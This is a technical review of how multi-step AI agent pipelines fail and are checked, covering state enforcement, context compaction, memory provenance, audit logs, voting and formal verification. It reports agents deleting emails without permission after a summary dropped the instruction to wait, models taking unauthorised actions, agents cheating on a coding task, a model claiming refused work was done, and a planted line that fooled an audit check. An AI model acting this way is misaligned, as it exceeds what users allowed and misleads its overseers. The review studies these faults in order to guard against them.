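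| An instruction based on the state, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, and a program that refused invalid actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one conversation, the user brought up a finished step under a new work-order number. The larger model noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. The success rate was 70% with an unverified status list that the model wrote itself, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that a model may be more likely to act on a status it has written than on one it has read.

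The difference between instruction and enforcement is less certain for the larger model. The main scoring counted a receipt quoted inside a refusal as an action, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when such receipts were not counted.

With enforcement, the result depends on the stored state rather than on whether the model follows instructions. When the researchers corrupted about two entries per conversation, success under enforcement fell from 98% to 41%. Errors by the matcher also reduced success. After a different model reworded the user's requests, the matcher still identified the right step about 98% of the time, but success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. A single matching error was enough to make the program refuse correct work or send the model a wrong instruction.

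Enforcement raised the larger model's score from 0.39 to 0.54 on a test with airline bookings, where a program could decide from the airline's policy whether to allow a change. On another test, where the model had to recognise from free text when to act, the smaller model scored 0.55 when the program enforced the matcher's judgement and 0.63 with the conversation alone. A designer would do better to have the program enforce rules it can check against its records, and to show the model the record where the decision takes judgement.

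### How stored state goes wrong

When a long-running agent nears the limit of its context, the software around it usually has a model summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other shortened contexts kept 17% of such constraints on average. When a separate call extracted the constraints and the program attached them to the summary, over 90% survived.

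Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied real coding sessions and found that summaries left out 6% of users' requirements for the product, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what not to touch. An agent can often recover product requirements by rereading its own files, but a ban on internet access may appear only in the context. Losses also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. In a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one rule on average and the tenth lacked nearly two, even though the model was prompted to include constraints. The missing rules did not explain why agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

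A record can also list work as finished when it isn't. In the purchasing project, the enforcing program at first reported a refused action to the model only on the next turn. In 70 of 86 such cases, the smaller model replied as though the work had been done. Reporting the refusal in the same turn fixed this. If the model had been allowed to update its own checklist, the checklist would have shown those refused actions as finished steps.

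Memory that lasts from one task to the next can also lose track of who made a claim. Suppose a user says "I live in Seattle" in one conversation, while in another the claim appears only in a document the agent reads. A model that condenses either conversation may store "The user lives in Seattle". Even if the claim is true, a later worker cannot tell whether the entry justifies changing the user's profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory method and model, and the one exception had stored none of the claims in question.

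When Zhan and colleagues gave models such memories without a record of their source, the models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test of a complete system, labelling each stored memory with the authority behind it cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%, so the labels did not work by making the agent refuse everything, although the system was already unreliable without them.

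*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes another fault, which occurs when a program undoes an agent's work. The program may restore the files but leave activations from the abandoned attempt in the memory of the server that runs the model. In tests the paper cites, these leftover activations changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. An inspector who read only the prompt could not have explained those decisions.

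An auditor needs a different record for each of these faults:

| Fault | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A summary without a constraint | The list of constraints before and after each summary, with a link to the full transcript |
| A false claim of completion | The tool call, its arguments and the result that the tool returned |
| Unverified content in memory | The source passage, the writer of the entry and the authority label |
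| An incomplete undo | Identifiers for the restored files, conversation and memory, and for the server's stored activations |

The software around the model has to write these records, because a model may misreport what it read or did. It also has to link each tool result to the call that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of text, made to look like evidence of a trusted source, caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

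They also tested how much such records help by planting faults in 120 runs and trying to trace each one to the step that caused it. They found the right step in 98.3% of runs with the full set of records, and in 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. When they removed only the links from each piece of content to its sources, they found it in 48.3%. The researchers chose the faults themselves and had designed the records to catch those kinds of faults, so the method would probably do worse on faults that nobody anticipated.

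### A faithful log can contain false statements

Suppose worker 2 in the invoice check mistakenly proposes 185.10 USD instead of 181.50. The contract requires an amount in dollars, so the program accepts it. The log correctly records that worker 2 proposed that figure. Replay will produce 185.10 every time, and the hashes will match. Only a checker that redoes the conversion would find the mistake.

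In the log of the clinical dashboard, for example, a model claimed a task on documenting rules at 21:55:44 and reported it complete 26 seconds later, with the acceptance result "Rules documented: true". All 30 completions in the log came with similarly positive results. Replaying the log can confirm that the model made the report, but someone would have to read the document to find out whether it was any good.

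In *ESAA-Security*, Dos Santos Filho (2026) adapted the design to software security reviews. A model must claim a task before starting work and supply evidence when it finishes. He concedes that weak checks would still produce "well-governed but substantively weak audits". Sterling's design comes with a mathematical proof that no agent's proposal can break the stated rules. The proof does not cover whether the rules suit their purpose or whether the software correctly records outside information.

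One precaution is to log what happened separately from what it means. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a version of the design for developers who switch between coding agents, has software copy the visible conversation into the log mechanically and leaves interpretation to a later stage. For the invoice check, the entry would be "worker 2 proposed 181.50" rather than "the sum is 181.50", and a checker's verdict would be a separate entry.

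A receipt is stronger evidence that a step was done than the model's report, provided that the model cannot write the receipt itself. The main purchasing tests did use a line in the model's reply as the receipt, but this worked because writing that line counted as doing the step. In a version with real tools, the tool wrote the work-order number to a file when it ran. This proves only that the tool ran, since a payment tool would leave the same kind of receipt after paying the wrong amount.

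## How do errors add up over many steps, and can voting remove them?

Worker 2's wrong figure of $185.10 stayed in the record, and every later step would build on it. A longer pipeline has more chances for such an error. If each of s steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them are correct with probability p^s.

| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success is an even bet |
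|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that accuracy gains that look minor on a test of single steps matter more over long tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer.

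The formula p^s assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that no later step repairs an earlier error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on models that worked in a single context. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Qwen3-32B did best among those that answered without reasoning first, but it still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

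Accuracy fell partly because the context grew longer and partly because it contained the model's earlier errors. The more errors the researchers inserted into a model's earlier answers, the lower its accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The best of these in 2025, GPT-5, carried out over 2,100 steps in a single reply.

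A worker that sees only the current state doesn't see a history of earlier mistakes that could lead it to make more. Meyerson and colleagues found that per-step error rates hardly changed as they added disks to the Towers of Hanoi, which makes the task longer but leaves each step much the same. So if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing s steps without an error should be fairly close to p^s. With p = 0.99 and a million steps, that chance is about 1 in 10^4365.

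### A vote on every step

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab solved a million-step puzzle with a system called MAKER. It gives each worker a single move, puts that move to a vote, and discards replies that look unreliable.

The voting rule is "first-to-ahead-by-k". The controller repeatedly sends the same prompt until one answer has k more votes than any other. An answer consists of the move and the position after it, and two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly.

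It is possible to work out how often the right answer wins. Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong replies agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1−p)^w. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence, which has probability p^w · (1−p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a losing twin, the right answer wins (p/(1−p))^k times as often as the wrong one, which gives:

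```
P(one step right)    = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)
P(all s steps right) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)
```

With k = 1 the first reply decides, and the second line is p^s again. The puzzle with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error on one step | Expected errors in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
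| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each one-vote increase in the required lead, k, divides the error rate by about 99, so a small increase in k takes the pipeline from certain failure to near-certain success. This works only if p, the chance that a worker is right, is above one half. If a worker is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and 2% at k = 10, because a larger k makes the more common answer more likely to win. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

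Voting is also cheap when p is high. The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes. The k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.99, a 90% chance of a perfect run takes k = 2 for a thousand steps and k = 4 for a million. If c is the cost of generating one step and each call does m steps, the whole run costs about

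```
c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))
```

At one step per call, the cost grows as s ln s. It grows exponentially with m, the number of steps per call, because two replies agree only if they match on every step, and a long reply is seldom right throughout. At p = 0.99, dividing by p^(m−1) alone multiplies the cost by 2.7 for 100 steps per call and by about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Raising p to 0.999 reduces the multiplier for 1,000 steps to 2.7. The law also leaves out the cost of reading the same instructions on every call, so it underestimates the cost of very small steps.

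### Throwing away suspicious replies

Some pipelines use a program to try to repair replies that arrive in the wrong format. MAKER discards these replies, along with any longer than 750 tokens, and queries the model again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They reason that when a step is this simple, a long or badly formatted reply probably means the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

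One worker had to make a move that did not involve the smallest disk. It missed that disk 2 was under the smallest disk and could not move, so it counted three legal moves, although the instructions specified only one. It then repeated the same reasoning, at one point raising the possibility that it had misunderstood the stacks, until it reached that round's limit of 2,048 tokens.

Error rates rose from around 1 in 1,000 for short replies to about 1 in 10 for replies over 700 tokens. Discarding the long replies barely changed the average error rate because there were so few of them. The benefit was fewer correlated errors, meaning mistakes that recur when the worker retries a step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. With the repairing program and the higher token limit, both were wrong on many more steps,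 and red-flagging removed some of these cases.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random steps and projected what each would cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and set k = 3 for a target success rate of 95%. The run produced all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three replies, and after the third round the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

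One step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 13 was alone on its peg, and another peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Some workers read the stack upside down, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of them then put disk 13 at one end of the written list and some at the other. Each vote included the new position, so votes for the wrong move were split between two candidates, which helped the right answer. Nobody has explained why this step was so much harder than a million similar ones.

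The run tested whether a pipeline can carry out a plan reliably, not whether models can find one, since the designers had supplied both the strategy and the steps. In a smaller experiment, they had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems by itself, with votes on both the splits and the answers. As k increased, accuracy reached 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This is closer to a task where nobody has worked out the steps, though multiplication also has a textbook procedure.

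### Steps that stay wrong

MAKER's formula uses the same p for every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, describes a puzzle where this assumption fails badly. In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones face each other in a row with one empty cell between them. A checker can move forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it. The aim is to swap the two sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers a side. As with MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy and each worker made one move.

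On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made mistakes on no more than about 8% of attempts at any step. On Checkers Jumping it was almost always right on most steps, but from n = 12 it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had such steps at n = 15. Voting cannot correct the errors at these steps, and if the wrong answer wins a single vote, the run is ruined because the next worker cannot detect that the position is wrong.

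On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a checker when it copied a long row of identical letters, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they did not test this. They are also unsure whether red-flagging could catch errors that a model makes consistently, though counting the checkers would probably catch these. MAKER's parser already rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and a similar rule would reject a board with one checker too many or too few. The voting pipeline in their comparison had no such rule, so their results show the limits of voting more than those of MAKER as a whole.

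LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. For each step, it works as follows:

1. Ask for the next move n times, each time in a separate call. If all the replies agree, accept the answer and go on.
2. If they disagree, ask a worker to continue for eight moves from the current position, and ask another to do so from the position one move earlier.
3. Discard the second continuation if its first move differs from the move already in the record, and ask again until one matches.
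4. Take from each continuation its answer for the step in dispute, and count it as a vote.
5. Repeat from the second stage until one answer leads by three votes.

A worker that looks ahead can notice that a bad move leads to trouble. Starting earlier also helps, because a step that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy in the middle of one. On its hardest step at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

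The success rates below are for complete solutions, with 50 runs for each figure:

| Model | Checkers a side | Moves | One move per call | With voting (k = 3) | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
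| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every 224-move puzzle, no 255-move puzzles and nearly every 288-move puzzle, so length alone can't explain the results. Success depended on whether puzzles of a given size happened to contain a step that the model consistently got wrong.

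The overlapping starts contributed most. For o4-mini at n = 13, success fell from 76% to 52% when inconsistent continuations were kept, to 28% without lookahead, and to 0% when all the votes came from the current position. But LEAD used about 7 million tokens for those 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

LEAD's first stage can also fail, because it accepts a wrong answer when all n replies agree on it. This happened often for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16. The researchers had to raise n to 70 in those two cases so that at least one reply would probably disagree and trigger the lookahead. They could see the need for this because they knew the right answers. In a pipeline where nobody knows them, agreement among 16 or 17 replies would have looked like strong evidence.

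Pushkin and Abbé also tried letting each worker make as many moves as it chose, with the next worker continuing from where it stopped. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better this way than with one move per call, so the smallest step is not always the safest. The likely reason is again that the model reached the hard steps in the middle of a reply. For the other models, single moves were generally more reliable.

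### What independence requires

The model produces each reply to the same prompt without seeing the others, so the replies are independent in that sense, but voting also needs errors to be spread fairly evenly over the steps. For example, two pipelines of 100 steps could each have an average error rate of 1%. In the first, every step has an error rate of 1%, and voting with k = 3 raises the chance of a perfect run from 37% to 99.99%. In the second, 99 steps never fail and one always does, so voting can never produce a perfect run.

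Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, put this into a formula. If pᵢ is the chance of a right reply on question i and p̄ is the average over all questions, the correlation between two replies from the same model is

```
ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄ · (1 − p̄))
```

The correlation between replies, ρ, is 0 for the first pipeline and 1 for the second. N replies are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.25, for example, a thousand votes are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

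In their experiments with 13 small open models, the results were on average within half a percentage point of what the formula predicts. On school mathematics problems, a single reply was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 replies was right 54% of the time. Voting recovered almost none of that difference. The prompt told the models to answer before explaining, which lowers accuracy, so the difference might be smaller for models that reason first.

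Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping were largely different for different models, which suggests that voting across models could correct errors that one model makes consistently. But a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to remove by voting.

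A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Voting still helps somewhat when errors overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the programs. With five programs voting, the share of problems solved rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if errors were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Switching models helped much more than switching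 programming languages or prompts.

A designer who simply assumes independence can end up with wildly optimistic figures. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a voting pipeline from the software company Lyzr. Its name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. They report that it meets this standard on business tasks such as checking invoices, using workers that are wrong 5% of the time and up to 13 votes per step. But their appendix explains that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. So these are calculated rates, with no count of actual defects behind them. (For 13 votes, that formula actually gives about 1 per million.)

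The same paper has a formula for correlated errors. It treats the workers as all right or all wrong together in a fraction ρ of cases, and as independent in the rest. The error rate is then at most

```
(1 − ρ) · (error rate if independent) + ρ · p_error
```

where p_error is the error rate of one worker. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different families of models. With workers that fail 5% of the time, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 per million. That is over a thousand times the standard they say they meet. They also state that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, at which their own formula allows an error rate of almost 5%, no better than a single worker's.

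### How to test for it

In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 programs that students had written from one specification for a missile-defence system. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

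Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 48 programs, written in three languages, that had passed a preliminary test, and ran them all on a million random inputs. The test compares two numbers. One is the count of inputs on which at least two programs fail. The other is the count to expect if each program kept its own failure rate but failed independently:

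```
expected = T · (1 − P₀ − P₁)
```

Here T is the number of inputs, P₀ the probability that no program fails on an input, and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 115, but the researchers found 429. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

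Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, even though the programs' errors were correlated. Part of this drop came from one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average. Any two better programs could outvote it. Voting did not remove the errors that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

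A designer can test whether a pipeline's errors are independent by running the same steps twice and counting those that go wrong both times. If each run fails on 50 of 1,000 steps, independent errors would overlap on an average of 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 steps. An overlap of 20 would be a clear sign that the errors are not independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 random steps before their long run and found no step that went wrong both times.

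That is a good sign, but 10,000 steps are a small sample of a million. If 3 steps in every 10,000 were always wrong, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and the full run would contain around 300 of them. The difficult step 10,241 was the only one of its kind, so the sample had about a 1% chance of including it. Pushkin and Abbé sampled every step of Checkers Jumping 50 times, which showed exactly where the hard steps were. This was practical because their puzzles had a few hundred steps.

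Both methods require knowing the right answers. Without them, repeated sampling shows only where a worker gives different answers to the same question. Suppose the invoices in the earlier example show one total before tax and another after it, and the worker always wrongly takes the first. Every vote will be unanimous, and finding the mistake will require a checker that does something other than ask for the figure again.

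## Can a step be checked by formal proof?

A solver or proof checker can test whether a step's conclusion follows from its premises, whereas a vote can only compare replies with each other. The premises and conclusion must first be written as formulas. The test is then mechanical, so its result doesn't depend on which answer a model is more likely to give. But a model usually writes the formulas, and most of the problems arise in that translation.

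### What a solver tests

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true. There may be infinitely many cases, so a solver looks for a counterexample instead of checking each one. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searches for values that make all the formulas true together. If no such values exist, the premises entail the conclusion.

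Step 2 of the invoice check converts 165 EUR to dollars. For the correct result, the solver gets four formulas:

```
eur = 165
rate = 1.10
usd = eur × rate
not (usd = 181.50)
```

The first three formulas imply that usd = 181.50, which contradicts the fourth, so the step passes. If worker 2 proposes 185.10 instead, the last formula becomes not (usd = 185.10), and the solver finds values that satisfy all four, with usd = 181.50. The premises therefore do not entail the worker's figure. A second test adds usd = 185.10 to the premises and produces a contradiction, which shows that the figure is also inconsistent with them.

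A third possible result is that the premises neither entail the figure nor rule it out. This happens if the formula usd = eur × rate is missing, because usd could then be anything. Few people would bother to write down that converting a sum means multiplying it by the rate, but the solver can use only the formulas it is given. Most steps in ordinary language rest on unstated premises of this kind.

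### Supplying the missing premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, described a way to find such premises automatically. Their system checks a finished chain of thought. A language model writes the formulas, and a solver called Z3 tests them. For each step in the chain, VeriCoT works as follows:

1. The model translates the step into a formula, reusing the names and functions from earlier steps. If it needs new ones, a second prompt adds them and the model tries again, up to three times. If the translation still fails, the program labels the step untranslatable.
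2. Z3 tests whether the formulas accepted so far rule out the new one. If they do, the step is contradictory.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes and its formula joins them.
4. If neither is the case, the model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and translates those too. The program drops any that contradict the accepted formulas, and Z3 repeats the entailment test with the rest.
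5. If the step still doesn't follow, it is unsupported.

Another model call can check whether each premise is in the document or, if the premise is common sense, whether it is acceptable. The chain is valid only if every step passes.

In one example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone. The model therefore adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and Z3 can then derive the step. This premise would not contradict the false step "Charlie is at most 15", although Feng and colleagues write that it would. It only sets an upper limit of 18, so Charlie could be 10, and the step would be classed as unsupported. For a contradiction, the model would also have to supply a lower limit on his age.

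Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model:

| | Rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Tax law (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Right answers among the other chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Right answers overall | 76% | 81% | 80% |

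(The third row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures.) The check separated good answers from bad ones fairly well on the puzzles, but in medicine and law, a chain that failed was almost as likely to have the right answer as any other. Most failures came from unsupported steps, some of which may have been sound but relied on premises that the model didn't find or couldn't translate.

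Only 1% to 3% of chains passed without the search for premises. A judging model accepted between 84% and 96% of the premises, depending on the test and the kind of premise, so the search also let in some doubtful ones. When Claude revised its failed chains using Z3's feedback, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but the share of right answers changed by less than two percentage points on each test, so the feedback mostly helped Claude write reasoning that Z3 could verify.

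### Checking while the model writes

In a pipeline, a check after the last step comes too late, because later workers have already built on the mistake. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next one. The model must write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge it relies on (such as "a father is a parent") and the conclusion. VeriCoT, by contrast, has to look for the premises afterwards.

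A second model, GPT-4o-mini, turns the three parts into formulas, and Z3 tests them in the way described above. A program then scores the step:

```
score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification
```

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and the formulas don't contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if Z3 proves the conclusion, and 0 if Z3 refutes it or can't parse the formulas. If Z3 can't decide, the step gets partial credit. The weight λ sets how much each score counts.

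The program accepts a step if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average so far is at least 0.5. It records Z3's result and the judgement on the background knowledge in an audit log. If the step fails, the model gets a short summary of the reasons from the log and rewrites it. After two failed attempts, the program accepts the version that scored best so that the work can continue. A finished chain can therefore contain failed steps, and a reader needs the log to find them.

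Hu and colleagues tried this with seven fairly small models on eight reasoning benchmarks. These are the averages for three of the models, without and with LogicTrack:

| Model | Right answers | Steps that did not pass | Right answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 78% | 37% → 19% | 22% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 57% | 42% → 19% | 9% → 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% → 81% | 63% → 55% | 19% → 27% |

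LogicTrack raised the share of verified steps much more than it improved the answers. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, but even it gave a right answer with a fully verified chain less than half the time. It also wrote the formulas and judged the background knowledge for all seven models, which may have helped it. On tax law, however, Gemini's share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%.

On the tax-law questions, the fidelity part of the score alone produced most of GPT-4o-mini's gain in accuracy, although it does not test whether the conclusion follows. Accuracy rose from 60% to 71% with fidelity alone and to 73% with the full score. But with fidelity alone, 37% of the model's steps still failed verification, compared with 11% under the full score. Telling a model that a premise was made up seems to help it find the right answer, but the solver's verdict is needed to get more steps that pass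 verification.

### Lean and its kernel

Z3 finds its own proofs, but only for limited kinds of formulas. For mathematics, researchers more often use Lean, a proof assistant. A person or a model has to supply the proof, and Lean checks it. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a proof works. The proof starts from a state, which is a list of goals, each with its hypotheses and a target to prove. An instruction called a tactic changes the state, for example by splitting a goal into two cases. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

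The conversion step could look like this in Lean:

```
example (eur rate usd : ℚ)
    (h1 : eur = 165) (h2 : rate = 1.10) (h3 : usd = eur * rate) :
    usd = 181.50 := by
  norm_num [h1, h2, h3]
```

h1 to h3 label the hypotheses, ℚ means the quantities are fractions, and the last line is a tactic that does the arithmetic. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in the finished proof. It rejects the proof if any inference is wrong, so only the kernel has to be trusted, and the proof can come from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

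A pipeline that checks steps with Lean can accept an unfinished proof, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of the missing part. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, noticed that Lean still reports success to the calling program when a proof contains "sorry", so their software counts any such proof as a failure.

A Lean proof also doesn't have to follow the reasoning in the step. Wang and colleagues give a competition problem about three whole numbers, a, m and c, that add up to 12. A person would prove the claim with a short argument about averages. The Lean proof lets each number run from 0 to 12 and checks all 2,197 combinations. If a worker gave a faulty argument for the same true claim, Lean would still accept the claim, and the error in the argument would go undetected.

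### How many steps Lean can check

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check written solutions to mathematics problems. The system splits a solution into steps and has GPT-4o write a Lean statement for each one. If a step rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one becomes the target. A prover, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Each step ends with one of four outcomes: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

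Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) became statements that Lean could read, and the prover proved 25,017 of those, or 57% of all steps. A model compared the statements with the original sentences and rated 19% of them a poor match.

An unproved step may be false, badly translated, or true but too hard for the prover, so the outcomes for single steps were weak evidence. Proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer 57% of the time, and unproved steps 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to score the whole sequence of outcomes and used the score to pick the best of five solutions. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 was right 49.1% of the time with a single solution and 55.1% with this selection. Selecting with a model trained to rate steps did better, at 58.1%, and combining the two methods reached 60.0%.

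Safe checks solutions after the model has finished them. HERMES, which Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, built on the same basic idea, lets the model request a check in the middle of its reasoning. It also tests the translation:

1. The model sends a step in English, together with the facts that the step relies on.
2. A second model translates it into a Lean statement, and Lean confirms that it can read the statement.
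3. A model translates the Lean statement back into English and compares the result with the original step. If they differ in meaning, the system tries again, with up to four translations in total.
4. A prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation.
5. The first model learns whether the step is proved, disproved or undecided, and carries on or changes course.

HERMES stores proved steps, and later statements can use the most relevant ones as hypotheses. It also tries to prove each step's negation, so unlike Safe, it can distinguish a false step from one that is merely hard to prove.

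Accuracy rose for all three models in the main tests. Each figure is for a single attempt, without and with HERMES:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% → 91.2% | 20.0% → 30.0% | 4.3% → 6.6% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% → 97.2% | 63.3% → 86.7% | 23.2% → 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% → 98.4% | 50.0% → 70.0% | 25.6% → 33.6% |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so DeepSeek's gain from 50% to 70% amounts to six problems. The paper's headline figure of 40% is the relative increase. Each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens, and the gains could be smaller for models allowed to reason at greater length.

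Translation quality strongly affected accuracy. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an earlier version, allowing one attempt at each translation instead of four cut accuracy on HARDMath2 from 30.3% to 16.6%. Replacing the prover with Lean's built-in tactics also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's AIME score from 66.7% to 50.0%.

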